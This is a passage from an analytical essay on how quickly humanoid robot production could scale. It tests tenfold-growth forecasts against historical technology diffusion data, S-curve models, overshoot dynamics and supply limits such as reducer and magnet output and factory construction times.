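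Two recent papers on wind and solar power cast doubt on how well the S-curve describes growth. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues used a statistical test to find the year when each country's growth changed from erratic to consistent. Worldwide, that happened in 1999 for onshore wind and 2010 for solar, when each supplied about 0.15% of electricity. Many countries then had a long period of fairly steady additions, with occasional spurts that often followed a change in policy. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026), by the same group, reports that the acceleration after take-off was brief.

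Jakhmola and colleagues exclude the years before take-off from their growth estimates, because growth in those years is a poor predictor of what comes later. Humanoid production is probably still in this erratic early period, so forecasters could learn little from its recent 4x growth or from a bad year in 2027.

### How long the early phase takes

Before a technology spreads widely, companies usually spend years trying out designs and selling to small markets. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured this period for 16 technologies that make or use energy. They counted from when companies first sold a continuing series of the product, rather than one-off machines, until 2.5% of potential users had adopted it.

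The phase lasted 22 years on average. It took four years for an oil-refining process, seven for jet aircraft, 14 for mobile phones, 15 for washing machines, 23 for cars, 35 for electric bicycles and 85 for stationary steam engines. The average rises to 75 years if the phase is measured from the earliest plausible start, such as the first prototype, to the latest plausible end. Bento and Wilson found no clear sign that the phase has become shorter for recent technologies. Golder and Tellis, by contrast, found that household goods introduced before the Second World War took 18 years to take off, while those introduced later took six.

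Applying the 2.5% mark to robots requires a guess at the size of the market. Todd thinks that demand for truly capable robots could quickly reach a billion a year. The early phase would then end at 25 million a year, more than 400 times the number of humanoids that makers seem likely to ship in 2026. Reaching that level would take 2.7 years if production grew tenfold annually and almost nine years if it doubled annually. In a smaller market, the phase would end sooner, but there would be less room for growth afterwards.

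Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, measured the early phase differently, by counting the years and units before new units reached a tenth of their eventual maximum size:

| Technology | Initial market | Years | Units built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | Developed countries | 40 | 3,500 |
| Natural gas power | Developed countries | 50 | more than 400 |
| Coal power | Developed countries | 50 | more than 775 |
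| Nuclear power | Developed countries | 10 | 25 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 15 to 100 | more than 1,400 |

The range for wind is wide because the count can start with either the first generators of the 1880s or the modern turbines of the 1970s.

Even the growth in unit size that followed was slow compared with the robot forecasts. The largest steam turbines in coal plants went from 300 megawatts in 1955 to 1,300 in 1973. That is a factor of 4.3 in 18 years, though Wilson calls it an order of magnitude. Danish wind turbines barely grew for two decades, and then the largest Vestas models grew by the same factor, from 0.7 to 3 megawatts, in about six years.

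The nuclear industry rushed through its early phase. The first commercial reactor, in 1956, had a capacity of 50 megawatts, and within a decade the largest reactors were five times that size. Wilson thinks the resulting complexity raised costs and helped to stall the industry in the late 1970s. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands also tried to build large wind turbines early and failed to create lasting industries, whereas Denmark succeeded after first building many small ones.

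The comparison is limited because robot makers do not need to build ever larger robots. In units, they are already well past this stage, since they made more humanoids in 2025 than the power industry built of any technology in the table during its early phase. But the Danish builders had years to see how their turbines aged, while robot makers growing tenfold a year would have very few old robots to learn from.

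### What separates fast products from slow ones

Small, cheap products generally spread faster. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared energy technologies ranging from light bulbs to power plants and found that those with a lower cost per unit went from 1% to 50% of their market more quickly. Buyers can pay for them without special financing, and makers get more practice because they build more units. The costs of smaller technologies also fell faster with experience.

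Unit cost, though, accounts for only 22% of the variation in how fast the technologies spread. Unit cost is much more closely tied to how long they last and how many parts they have. Cheap technologies tend to be simple and short-lived, so it is hard to tell which of these qualities affects how fast they spread.

Greene and colleagues found the same general pattern in a more varied set of technologies. Simple, standardized goods spread faster than complex or customized ones, and goods that needed less material per dollar of value spread faster than those that needed more. But among technologies bought mainly by companies, they found no link between speed and unit cost, material use or lifetime. That weakens the argument that robots will spread quickly because each one is small, since companies would probably buy most of the robots in a large expansion. No combination of characteristics they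 tried explained more than 32% of the differences in speed.

A humanoid is also closer to a car than to a smartphone in price and complexity, despite being smaller than a car. Todd expects a price of $10,000, which is roughly what it costs to make a car, and Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts.

#### Lifetime

Among the technologies that Greene and colleagues studied, those that wear out sooner spread faster. Wilson and colleagues did not test this link directly, but they argue that frequent replacement gives new designs more chances to be adopted. An office that keeps its phones for three years can switch to a better model much sooner than a utility that has just built a power station. If robots last only a few years, their owners can also switch to better ones quickly, though every replacement uses factory output that could otherwise increase the total number of robots.

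*Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy, 2025) shows that production peaks and then swings up and down when a technology spreads quickly relative to its lifetime, but rises smoothly to the level needed for replacements when it spreads slowly. Nuclear plants spread quickly relative to their lifetime and smartphones slowly, even though smartphones took far fewer years to spread. Smartphone makers could keep building factories because replacement sales were already growing as the number of first-time buyers levelled off. A robot that lasted ten years and reached most of its market in two would leave its makers with a lot of idle capacity.

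#### Infrastructure

Cars are a clear outlier in Wilson and colleagues' data. They are relatively small units but spread slowly because they changed transport infrastructure and the way people organized their lives. Bento and Wilson likewise found that early phases were shorter for technologies that could readily replace an existing one, such as wind turbines connected to an existing grid. They classified the technologies by judgement and had only 16 cases, so the result is suggestive at best.

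In Greene and colleagues' data, technologies that did not replace an existing one spread faster, which seems to contradict Bento and Wilson's finding. Both findings can be true, because Bento and Wilson timed the early phase and Greene and colleagues measured the spread that followed. A new product may get started sooner if it can use existing roads or power lines, and then spread more slowly if it has to replace a product people already own.

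Humanoid robots are easier to start using because they are meant to work in buildings and with tools designed for people. A warehouse, for example, would not have to be rebuilt around them. But they would replace human workers, and Todd expects some institutions to demand better-than-human performance before they allow this.

#### Parts from an older industry

Several of the fast-growing products inherited much of their supply chain from an existing industry. Smartphone makers used the factories and suppliers of the mobile phone business. Electric cars share their bodies, seats, tyres and brakes with other cars, and the car industry was already making tens of millions of vehicles a year when electric car sales more than doubled in 2021. Even so, neither product grew 3x in a year at large scale.

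Solar manufacturers at first got part of their silicon from chipmakers' leftovers. They outgrew that supply in the mid-2000s, and the resulting shortage slowed the industry's growth until new silicon plants opened. Humanoid robot makers growing tenfold a year would soon face a similar shortage of precision gearboxes.

People disagree about how much of a humanoid the car industry can already make. Todd and Kokotajlo both expect car factories to be useful. A commenter under Todd's post argued that electric cars are simple machines that tolerate a lot of error, and that medical robots and the chambers used in chipmaking are closer comparisons. The commenter said workers still build those largely by hand, and thought that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The commenter gave no data for that figure, but the answer does depend on how precisely robots must be built.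 Production could grow like that of electric cars if robot joints can be made to carmakers' tolerances, but if they need a surgical robot's precision and each robot needs long calibration, there is no large industry to convert.

### Products that never took off

Nearly all of these numbers come from products that succeeded. Bento and Wilson chose only technologies that had reached a mass market, and Golder and Tellis's averages are for products that took off. The seven products in the first table are famous because they sold so well. The average of six years to take-off therefore applies only to new products that take off.

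The Japanese company SoftBank launched Pepper, a wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body, in 2014 and offered it to shops and homes as a greeter and companion. SoftBank stopped production in 2020 after making about 27,000. Someone looking only at Pepper's early sales could easily have placed it at the bottom of an S-curve.

The samples can also leave out fast-growing technologies. Wilson excluded solar panels and mobile phones from the 2012 analysis because they were not yet close enough to a ceiling for a reliable fit. Both were growing quickly, so excluding them may make growth look slower than it was.

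On balance, though, counting only successful products should make growth look faster, because failures would lower the average. These averages therefore probably overstate how fast a product that has not yet proved useful will grow.

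## How long fast growth lasts and why it slows

Industries tend to grow more slowly as they get older. In *Secular Movements in Production and Prices* (1930), the economist Simon Kuznets tried to measure this slowdown by fitting curves that level off at a ceiling to production records he had collected from five countries (Lundberg, *Simon Kuznets' Contribution to Economics*, 1971).

In *Retardation in the Growth of Industries*, Burns (1934) tested the idea on American production from about 1870 to 1929 by measuring how quickly each industry's annual multiplier fell. Pig iron production, for example, grew 8.5% a year in 1875, 7.2% in 1885 and 5.9% in 1895, so its multiplier fell by about 1.2% a decade. Growth slowed in 92 of the 104 industries and products with continuous records. In 122 of a larger set of 142, it slowed faster than American population growth did.

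Burns admits that some of the slowdown is arithmetic, because an industry can't sustain the percentage growth it had when its output was small. But most of his records begin after that stage. Growth seemed to speed up in seventeen series, though several of these were for declining industries such as whaling, where output was only shrinking more slowly. Burns could trace eight of the seventeen further back, and growth in seven of those had slowed over the longer period.

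No industry slowed steadily, so a single good or bad year for robots would be weak evidence about the trend. The slowing Burns measured was also tiny compared with the slowing that would make the robot forecasts wrong. Aluminum slowed the most, with its annual growth multiplier falling by 11.5% a decade. At that pace, a multiplier of 10 would still be 9.9 a year later. The fastest wartime growth ended much more abruptly. American tank production grew 12x, then 6.2x, then 1.2x in consecutive years. Burns gives good evidence that growth slows, but his figures are a poor guide to how soon tenfold growth would slow.

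### Why industries slow down

Burns thought slower population growth explained little of the slowdown, except for food and other staples. He put more weight on competition between industries for customers and for the means of production.

A new product sells quickly at first because some people are eager to try it. The remaining customers are more attached to what they already use, and by the time the maker reaches them, newer products are competing for their money. Customers also learn to get the same result with less of the product. American power stations burned 6.4 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1902 and 1.68 pounds in 1929, and this saving slowed the coal industry's growth even as electricity boomed. The same could happen with robots. If next year's robot works twice as fast, a warehouse needs half as many for the same job, so it could buy fewer unless cheaper work leads it to take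 on much more.

Growing industries also compete for capital, workers and materials. A young industry can avoid much of this competition by using the existing capacity of older ones. Burns notes that the first car makers did little more than assemble parts from metalworking and woodworking firms and bodies from carriage makers. Ukraine's drone makers similarly began with parts for civilian drones. Once an industry outgrows its suppliers, somebody has to pay for new plants and find people to run them.

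Kuznets thought the most important cause of slowing growth was that technical progress slows down within each industry. According to Burns, Kuznets found this in cotton, wool, iron and steel, shoes and paper, with copper as the only exception. Burns gives the example of the steam engine, whose coal use Smeaton and Watt cut from 30 pounds per horsepower-hour to 9 between 1769 and 1778. That saved 21 pounds, and later inventors could save at most the remaining 9.

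This argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on savings measured in pounds, whereas the experience curve describes proportional cuts. Going from nine pounds to one would be a larger proportional cut. On the experience curve, progress slows mainly because cumulative production takes longer to double. Slower growth therefore makes prices fall more slowly, which gives people less reason to buy more.

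Some of these causes take decades to have much effect. Over five years, cautious customers and shortages of parts, factories and trained people are the causes most likely to slow robot production.

### The logistic and Gompertz curves

Kuznets used two kinds of S-curve. One was the logistic curve, which Greene and colleagues also fitted to their national records. The other was the Gompertz curve:

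*y* = *K* × e^(−*b* e^(−*ct*))

As on the logistic curve, output *y* rises towards a ceiling *K* over time *t*. Here *b* sets the position of the curve and *c* sets its speed. The two curves slow down differently, which is easiest to see from their continuous growth rates, where *k* is again the logistic curve's early rate:

- logistic: *k* × (1 − *y*/*K*)
- Gompertz: *c* × ln(*K*/*y*)

On the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that output has reached. It has fallen by only 1% when output is 1% of the ceiling, and by half when output is half the ceiling. On the Gompertz curve, every tenfold rise in output lowers the growth rate by the same amount, even when output is far below the ceiling. The yearly increase in units is largest when output is at 50% of the ceiling on the logistic curve and at 37% on the Gompertz curve.

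Suppose production starts at 10,000 robots a year, growth starts at a continuous rate *k* of 2.30 (tenfold a year), and buyers will never want more than a billion robots a year. The ceiling is five tenfold rises above the starting point, so on the Gompertz curve each tenfold rise removes a fifth of the original growth rate, and *c* is 0.2 per year.

| Years from start | Logistic output (annual multiplier) | Gompertz output (annual multiplier) |
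|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 (10.0x) | 81,000 (8.1x) |
| 2 | 999,000 (10.0x) | 445,000 (5.5x) |
| 3 | 9.9 million (9.9x) | 1.8 million (4.1x) |
| 4 | 91 million (9.2x) | 5.7 million (3.1x) |
| 5 | 500 million (5.5x) | 14 million (2.6x) |
| 6 | 909 million (1.8x) | 31 million (2.2x) |

The logistic curve suits a market that gradually runs out of buyers. On that curve, a ceiling of a billion hardly affects growth until the fifth year. If growth falls well below tenfold before then, it must be because suppliers cannot keep up, money runs short, or the robots are not useful enough for buyers to want anything like a billion a year. Limited usefulness means a lower ceiling, and each tenfold cut in the ceiling makes the slowdown come a year earlier. With a ceiling of 1 million, output would be about 500,000 after two years and 910,000 after three, and would then almost stop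 growing.

The Gompertz curve has no such simple explanation. It describes growth whose rate falls from the start, and on it production would take 14 years to reach 500 million robots a year. Production of wartime aircraft and Ukrainian drones looks more like this curve, since growth slowed early, while the armed forces still wanted many more. Humanoid production is also already growing well below tenfold a year, and a ceiling of a billion cannot be the reason.

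### How long fast phases have lasted

*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, reports that growth lasts eight to ten years after take-off, in line with the eight years that Golder and Tellis found for household goods. Sales then fall by 15 to 32%. The notes link a fast take-off to a fast decline through information cascades, in which people copy one another's decisions to buy and, later, to stop buying.

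New energy technologies grew more slowly but for longer. Kramer and Haigh found that their growth was exponential for a few decades and then became roughly linear. When energy supply grows linearly, equipment manufacturers' own growth has nearly stopped. Supply depends on the stock of equipment, so if supply rises by the same amount each year, manufacturers sell about the same amount of new equipment each year, apart from replacements.

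Faster growth has lasted for much shorter periods. The table below shows how many consecutive years output grew by at least the given multiple, using production figures from the war, the emergencies since 2020 and peacetime industries.

| Product | Years at 10x or more | Years at 3x or more | Years at 2x or more | Total growth while at 2x or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | 1.7 | at least 1.7 | at least 1.7 | 2,000x |
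| Penicillin | 1 | 2 | about 6 | roughly 6,500x |
| Drones made in Ukraine | 1 | 1 | 2 | 440x |
| American tanks | 1 | 2 | 2 | at least 75x |
| American airframes, by weight | 0 | 2 | 3 | 30x |
| American combat aircraft, by number | 0 | 1 | 3 | 18x |
| Starlink satellites | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7x |
| Ford Model T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5x |
| American 155mm shells | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2x |
| Humanoid robots | 0 | about 4 so far | about 4 so far | about 200x |

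The counts could be off by up to a year, because a burst of growth that starts mid-year is split between two calendar years. The figure for penicillin's last four years is an average based on a weak source.

None of the machines in the table had more than one year of tenfold growth. DDT had the longest run, about 20 months, starting from 1,000 pounds a month. Five years of tenfold growth would be three times as long as DDT's run, and the total increase would be 15 times penicillin's.

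Humanoid robot production supports the forecasts better than any other case. It has grown by an average of more than 3x a year since 2022, a rate no other product in the table sustained for as long. But it started at about 250 robots a year, while tank and aircraft makers were already producing more than 10,000 a year during some of their fastest growth.

Shortages and then smaller orders ended the fast growth in American aircraft production, and a lack of money probably ended it for Ukraine's drones. Covid-19 vaccines were the only emergency product that clearly reached the limit of demand.

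### Overshoot

The example with a billion robots a year assumed a ceiling on annual production. For a machine that lasts several years, a ceiling on the number in use makes more sense. Businesses want a certain number of robots at work, and once they have them, they buy only replacements. Production can therefore rise far above its long-run level before falling back, which is called overshoot.

Suppose the stock follows a logistic curve with growth rate *k* up to a ceiling *K*, and each unit lasts *L* years on average. In the long run, factories need to make *K*/*L* replacement units a year. While the stock is growing, additions to it peak at *kK*/4 a year, when half the stock is in place. This peak is *kL*/4 times the long-run level, so production overshoots if *kL* is greater than 4. Le Bihan and colleagues also count the replacements needed during the growth phase, and find that overshoot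 happens when an industry installs more than about 60 to 70% of the final stock within one average lifetime.

Nuclear power is the paper's main example. World capacity levelled off at about 364 gigawatts, with a *k* of 0.23 per year and an assumed plant life of 50 years. The formula gives a peak of 21 gigawatts of new plants a year, in 1982, compared with long-run replacement needs of 7. By the 2000s, new connections had fallen by almost 90%. They fell below the replacement level because few plants were old enough to need replacing. The model implies another, smaller wave of building when the plants of the 1980s wear out.

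The close match with history is less impressive than it seems because Le Bihan and colleagues fitted their curve to total capacity. New connections are mostly the yearly change in that total, so the model was almost certain to reproduce the peak. It also takes the ceiling as given and does not explain why countries stopped at 364 gigawatts. But the basic logic of overshoot does not depend on how well the model fits nuclear power.

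If robot production initially grew tenfold a year and the robots lasted more than about a year and a half, production would rise above its long-run level and then fall. With Todd's three-year life, the peak would be at least 1.7 times the long-run level, and with a ten-year life, at least 5.8 times. If the world wanted 3 billion robots that lasted three years each, factories would eventually make 1 billion a year, but at least 1.7 billion a year at the peak. A year after the peak, first-time purchases would be down by two thirds, and most of the robots would still be too new to replace.

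Investors who expected this might refuse to fund the last few factories. Le Bihan and colleagues warn that long periods of low use could strand a company's assets and discourage investment. Robot production could therefore slow well before the market was full. Very high profits would weaken this effect. If margins were near the 90% or more that Todd expects at first, a factory might pay for itself before the peak passed. However, margins would probably shrink as production grew.

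Companies can also soften the fall by shortening a product's effective lifetime, as phone makers do when they bring out new models so that people replace working phones. Varied lifetimes spread out the later waves of replacement, but they do not lower the first peak. A country with too many factories can export, though that stops helping once the whole world has enough robots.

Production can also fall for reasons outside the market. Denain and Rivière note that wartime production dropped sharply as soon as demand disappeared, long before the weapons wore out.

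### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Early production figures contain almost no information about the ceiling. The table shows three logistic paths that start at 10,000 robots a year with the same tenfold growth and differ only in their ceilings.

| Ceiling on annual production | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 990,000 | 9.1 million | 50 million | 91 million |
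| 1 billion | 999,000 | 9.9 million | 91 million | 500 million |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 10 million | 99 million | 909 million |

After two years, the highest and lowest paths are 1% apart, even though one ceiling is a hundred times the other. After three years, they are about 10% apart. Research firms' counts of humanoid shipments for 2025 differ by over 40%, so nobody could detect either gap. The paths clearly separate in the fourth year, but by then companies would already have had to decide how many factories to build for the fifth.

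Mercure (2013) points out in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* that fitting a logistic curve reliably requires data from beyond its midpoint. If robot production levels off at a billion a year, those data won't exist until factories make more than 500 million a year. Mercure instead uses how long the machines last and how fast the industry can build them to work out how fast a technology spreads. Denain and Rivière do something similar for robots by estimating construction times and the supply of parts.

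Even long records can mislead. Burns fitted his data with curves that rise to a peak and then fall, and calculated that aluminum would peak in 1924 and steel in 1929. He warned readers not to treat these dates as predictions, and thought both industries' true peaks were probably far in the future. He was right, and within 15 years American factories were making several times as much aluminum. Lundberg also considers Kuznets's broader thesis, that growth tends towards stagnation in the long run, open to criticism.

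The ceiling can also move. In a chart reproduced by Mercure, cars' share of all vehicles in the United States followed a logistic curve and passed that of horse-drawn carriages around 1915, but the total number of vehicles was growing exponentially at the same time. An estimate that took the number of carriages in 1900 as the ceiling for cars would have been far too low. Estimates of robot demand that start from the number of people now doing manual work could be too low for the same reason, or too high if many of those jobs go to machines that are not humanoid.

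### Whether new products can renew growth

A new product or process can start an industry on another S-curve. Burns found several cases, though he considered them rare.

American sulphur is the most dramatic example. Large deposits in Louisiana lay under quicksand, out of reach of ordinary mining. In 1901 a company began using Herman Frasch's method of melting the sulphur underground and pumping it up. Output rose from 5,000 tons in 1902 to 85,000 in 1904, or 4.1x a year. It then grew 1.4x a year to 1908, and only 1.09x a year from 1908 to 1929. Rice growing sped up again after farmers from the wheat states brought their machinery to Louisiana in the 1880s, and rubber imports grew faster again when cars needed tires. In each case growth later slowed. Petroleum was an exception, since Burns found no slowing between 1910 and 1929.

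Robots have also had second waves of growth. Robotic arms revived in the 2010s, and Denain and Rivière report that robotic lawn mowers are growing by more than 300% a year (over 4x), while wheeled robots, the category that includes them, are growing only 1.22x a year.

The lawn mowers show why new products rarely keep a whole industry growing tenfold. A new product starts small compared with what the industry already makes. Suppose factories make 10 million robots a year, including 10,000 of a new kind. If production of the new kind grows tenfold, it adds 90,000 robots, or less than 1% of the total. For the total to grow tenfold, the new kind would have to reach 90 million within the year. Successive products can keep an industry growing for decades, but they are much less able to make up for a year in which existing products don't grow tenfold.

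Better software is a more promising way to renew growth, because it could make the same robot useful for many more jobs without a new production line. This would raise the ceiling of the logistic curve. Suppose the robots are at first good enough for a market of only 10 million a year. After three years of growth from 10,000 a year, output would be 5 million, compared with 9.9 million if the ceiling were a billion. If an improvement then raised the ceiling to a billion, growth would return to nearly tenfold a year, and production would be less than four months behind where it would have been with the higher ceiling from the start. If the improvement came two years later, production would be two years behind. In either case, tenfold growth would return only if factories and their suppliers could expand that fast.

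## Factories and parts that limit robot production

In *How quickly could robots scale up*, Todd estimates that converted car factories could be making roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. He starts with world production of 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. At about 80 kg per humanoid, the same weight comes to 1.7 billion robots. He then assumes that the conversion would be only 50% efficient, which leaves about 840 million.

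People would still want cars, so perhaps only half the factories would convert, and Todd has accepted that a kilogram of robot may need twice as much processing as a kilogram of car. These two corrections cut the figure to about 210 million robots a year, which is still 13,000 times humanoid production in 2025.

A more serious problem is that a product's weight is a poor guide to how much work it takes to make. Under Todd's assumptions, a plant would make about nine humanoids in place of one car. Nine humanoids contain around 200 precision gearboxes, according to Denain and Rivière's parts list, while an electric car typically has one or two fairly simple ones.

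An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year and that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots. At those rates, the factories that now make 90 million cars a year could make about 80 million humanoids, a tenth of Todd's figure. Robots are smaller than cars, so engineers may find ways to pack the production lines more tightly, but to reach Todd's figure they would have to make nine robots in the space now used to make one car.

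The commenter who expected mass production to take 20 years also thought that Todd was looking at the wrong factories, because final assembly rarely limits production. Suppliers of motors, pumps and seats surround a big car plant such as Volkswagen's in Wolfsburg, those suppliers have their own suppliers further away, and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The commenter also imagined robots with 240 degrees of freedom (independent movements), all needing calibration. That number seems exaggerated, since the research firm Adamas Intelligence assumes 30 to 40 for a professional humanoid.

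Batteries are less of a problem than some people fear. Todd puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus at 0.3 kW, so a battery for an eight-hour shift would hold 2.4 kWh. A billion robots a year would need 2.4 billion kWh of batteries, slightly more than the 2 billion kWh that Denain and Rivière think the world now makes each year. Todd also mentions a suggestion that a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production, but to need ten times current output, each robot would have to carry about 20 kWh, as much as a small electric car.

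Magnets would be harder to supply in the quantities needed. Robot motors use strong neodymium-iron-boron magnets, and Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that 10 billion humanoids would use 186 times the world's annual output. At that rate, current output could supply about 54 million humanoids a year if nobody else bought any magnets. Makers could switch to other magnets or to magnet-free motors, though this would increase demand for other materials, such as copper.

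### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint, although ten to twelve is more common. Elsewhere, a comparable factory typically takes two years or more.

In the West, converting a car plant would be quicker than building a new factory. American companies can refit a car plant in six to ten months, and Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. But Ford was switching from one kind of car to another, so a switch to robots would probably take longer.

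The estimate of 0.09 robots per square foot comes from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory run by the American company Agility Robotics. It makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of the target, at least 12 times its current output, so the estimate depends heavily on a planned increase in production.

At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and Denain and Rivière expect that another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. They think most of the jobs are easy enough that companies could train people during construction.

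The estimate of 120,000 operating workers may be much too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and the same ratio of staff to floor space would mean almost 800,000 workers for 10 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab is above their range and expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot. With 120,000 workers, each would have to make 83 robots a year, compared with 12 at RoboFab if it meets 60% of its target. An industry that could hire from carmakers could manage even 800,000 workers, but finding and training them in a year would be much harder.

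Once a plant exists, its output can rise quickly. The American company Figure says its factory went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. The company calls this a 24-fold improvement, but daily output would rise that much only if the line ran around the clock. With one eight-hour shift a day, it would rise eightfold. The factory had delivered just over 350 robots of that model in total.

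### Ordering ten times the space in advance

If a factory takes a year to build, next year's output depends on what companies start building now. For output to grow tenfold, they must start adding nine times the floor space now in use, while customers are still buying only a tenth as many robots as all the factories together will make.

More generally, if output is to grow by a factor of *m* a year and a factory takes *T* years to build, the space under construction must be *m*^*T* − 1 times the space in use. The table assumes that existing factories are full and that output per square foot stays the same.

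| Time to build | Space under construction at 2x a year | At 4x a year | At 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.4 times the space in use | 1 time | 2.2 times |
| 9 months | 0.7 times | 1.8 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 year | 1 time | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2 years | 3 times | 15 times | 99 times |

Slow construction is a much bigger problem when production grows tenfold a year than when it doubles. At tenfold growth, a country where factories take two years to build would need 99 times its existing factory space under construction. Building that much would be a huge bet on future demand. If companies built for tenfold growth and sales grew only 3.4x, as humanoid shipments may this year, two thirds of the floor space would stand idle.

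The amount of construction needed also becomes daunting after a few years. Going from 16 million humanoids a year to 160 million would take about 290 more factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Most of them would have to be built at the same time, and at 2,000 builders each, all 290 would take about 580,000 construction workers.

Assembly capacity does not yet limit robot production, because several companies have built far ahead of demand. RoboFab has room for many times its present output. Tesla has converted its Model S and Model X lines in Fremont to build Optimus robots, according to The Next Web, and the space is meant for a million a year. Building that many would take about twice as many of certain gearboxes as the world now makes.

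### Reducers

These gearboxes are called reducers. An electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force. A reducer sits between the motor and the joint and trades speed for torque, so a small motor can lift a heavy arm. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute with, after friction losses, almost 100 times the torque.

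A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers, which Denain and Rivière divide into three main types. Their robot is a low- to mid-range model without very dexterous hands. It has 12 strain wave gears, a figure inferred from their other numbers.

| Type of reducer | Typical joints | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids it could supply per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
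| Cycloidal, or RV | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, or harmonic | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

In planetary reducers, small gears circle a central one. Strain wave reducers are precise and compact because they bend a thin, flexible gear in a controlled way (Global Times, *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand*, 2026).

The current supply of reducers limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Production growing tenfold a year from 16,000 would reach that limit in 18 months. Even if engineers could use all three types of reducer interchangeably, the limit would rise only to about 770,000 humanoids a year (17 million reducers at 22 per robot), which production would reach about two months later.

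The true cap is probably lower, since makers of factory robots and other machines buy reducers too. Better hands would lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised units that produce movement) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs this complex could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, the supply of those gears would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers, which existing factories may not be able to make in volume.

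But a robot that moves boxes does not need such hands, and better software can make up for simple hardware. The company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with basic grippers.

### The other parts

Denain and Rivière calculated similar ceilings for other parts. The last column shows how long production would take to reach each one, starting from 16,000 humanoids a year and growing tenfold annually.

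| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply could support | Time to reach the ceiling at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 18 months |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 22 months |
| Torque sensors; high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 23 months |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 24 months |
| Ball screws; lead screws | 2.5 million | 26 months |
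| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 28 months |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 29 months |

At tenfold growth a year, production would reach every ceiling in the table within a year of reaching the first, so solving the reducer shortage alone would gain very little time. If production only doubled each year, it would take five years to reach the first ceiling and more than eight to reach the last, so suppliers could deal with them one at a time.

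Common parts such as cameras, bearings and wiring would take much longer to limit production. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the 7 billion cameras the world makes each year. But Todd's billion robots could need a large share of the world's camera output.

All these ceilings are rough. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard parts list and companies keep their supply data private. Denain and Rivière think their figures for parts other than reducers are probably too low for the same reason.

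Their figure for strain wave reducers could be too high. Makers shipped only 1.4 million for robots in China in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*, which also says a humanoid typically needs 14 to 20. That would be enough for 70,000 to 100,000 humanoids. The count leaves out other countries and other uses, but these seem unlikely to account for another 10 million, especially since China installs most of the world's new industrial robots.

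### How fast suppliers were growing in 2026

Most of the evidence from suppliers points to annual doubling, not tenfold growth. Laifual, the second-largest maker by volume in China's market for robotic strain wave reducers, sold 143,000 in 2024 and 292,000 in 2025. It could make 39,600 a month at the end of 2025 and 64,800 in July 2026, and was aiming for 80,000 by the end of 2026, according to Laifual (2026). Reaching that target would multiply its capacity by 2.0 in a year, while tenfold growth would require almost 400,000 a month.

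Reducers may not have limited humanoid production much so far, though supply seems tight. Laifual was using 95% of its capacity and had orders for more than 400,000 reducers, which would take over six months to make at July's capacity. But its average price fell from about 795 yuan in 2023 to 571 in 2025 as it cut prices to win customers, which would be odd in a severe shortage.

Denain and Rivière are fairly optimistic about how easily the supply of reducers could grow, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese suppliers also accept low margins and work close to their customers. Gasgoo is more cautious, saying that a new company needs at least three to five years to reach stable mass production. Only two Chinese companies were delivering strain wave reducers for humanoids in volume at the end of 2025.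 If newcomers take that long, most of the growth over the next few years has to come from existing makers.

The consultancy China Insights expects shipments of these reducers in China to grow about 1.7x a year, reaching 20.7 million in 2030, with 82% going to humanoids. At 14 to 20 reducers per robot, that would be enough for about 850,000 to 1.2 million humanoids, close to Bank of America's forecast for that year.

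EYOU Robot of Shanghai makes integrated joints, which combine a motor, a reducer and electronics. It sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, roughly a tenfold increase, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). At 30 joints per humanoid, a million would be enough for about 33,000 robots. But the shipment figure is a forecast that EYOU's brand director gave in August, and one company can grow by taking customers from others. EYOU also benefits from China's dense supply base. An interviewee told Global Times that about 80% of their core components, and the factories that make them, lie within 10 km in Shenzhen.

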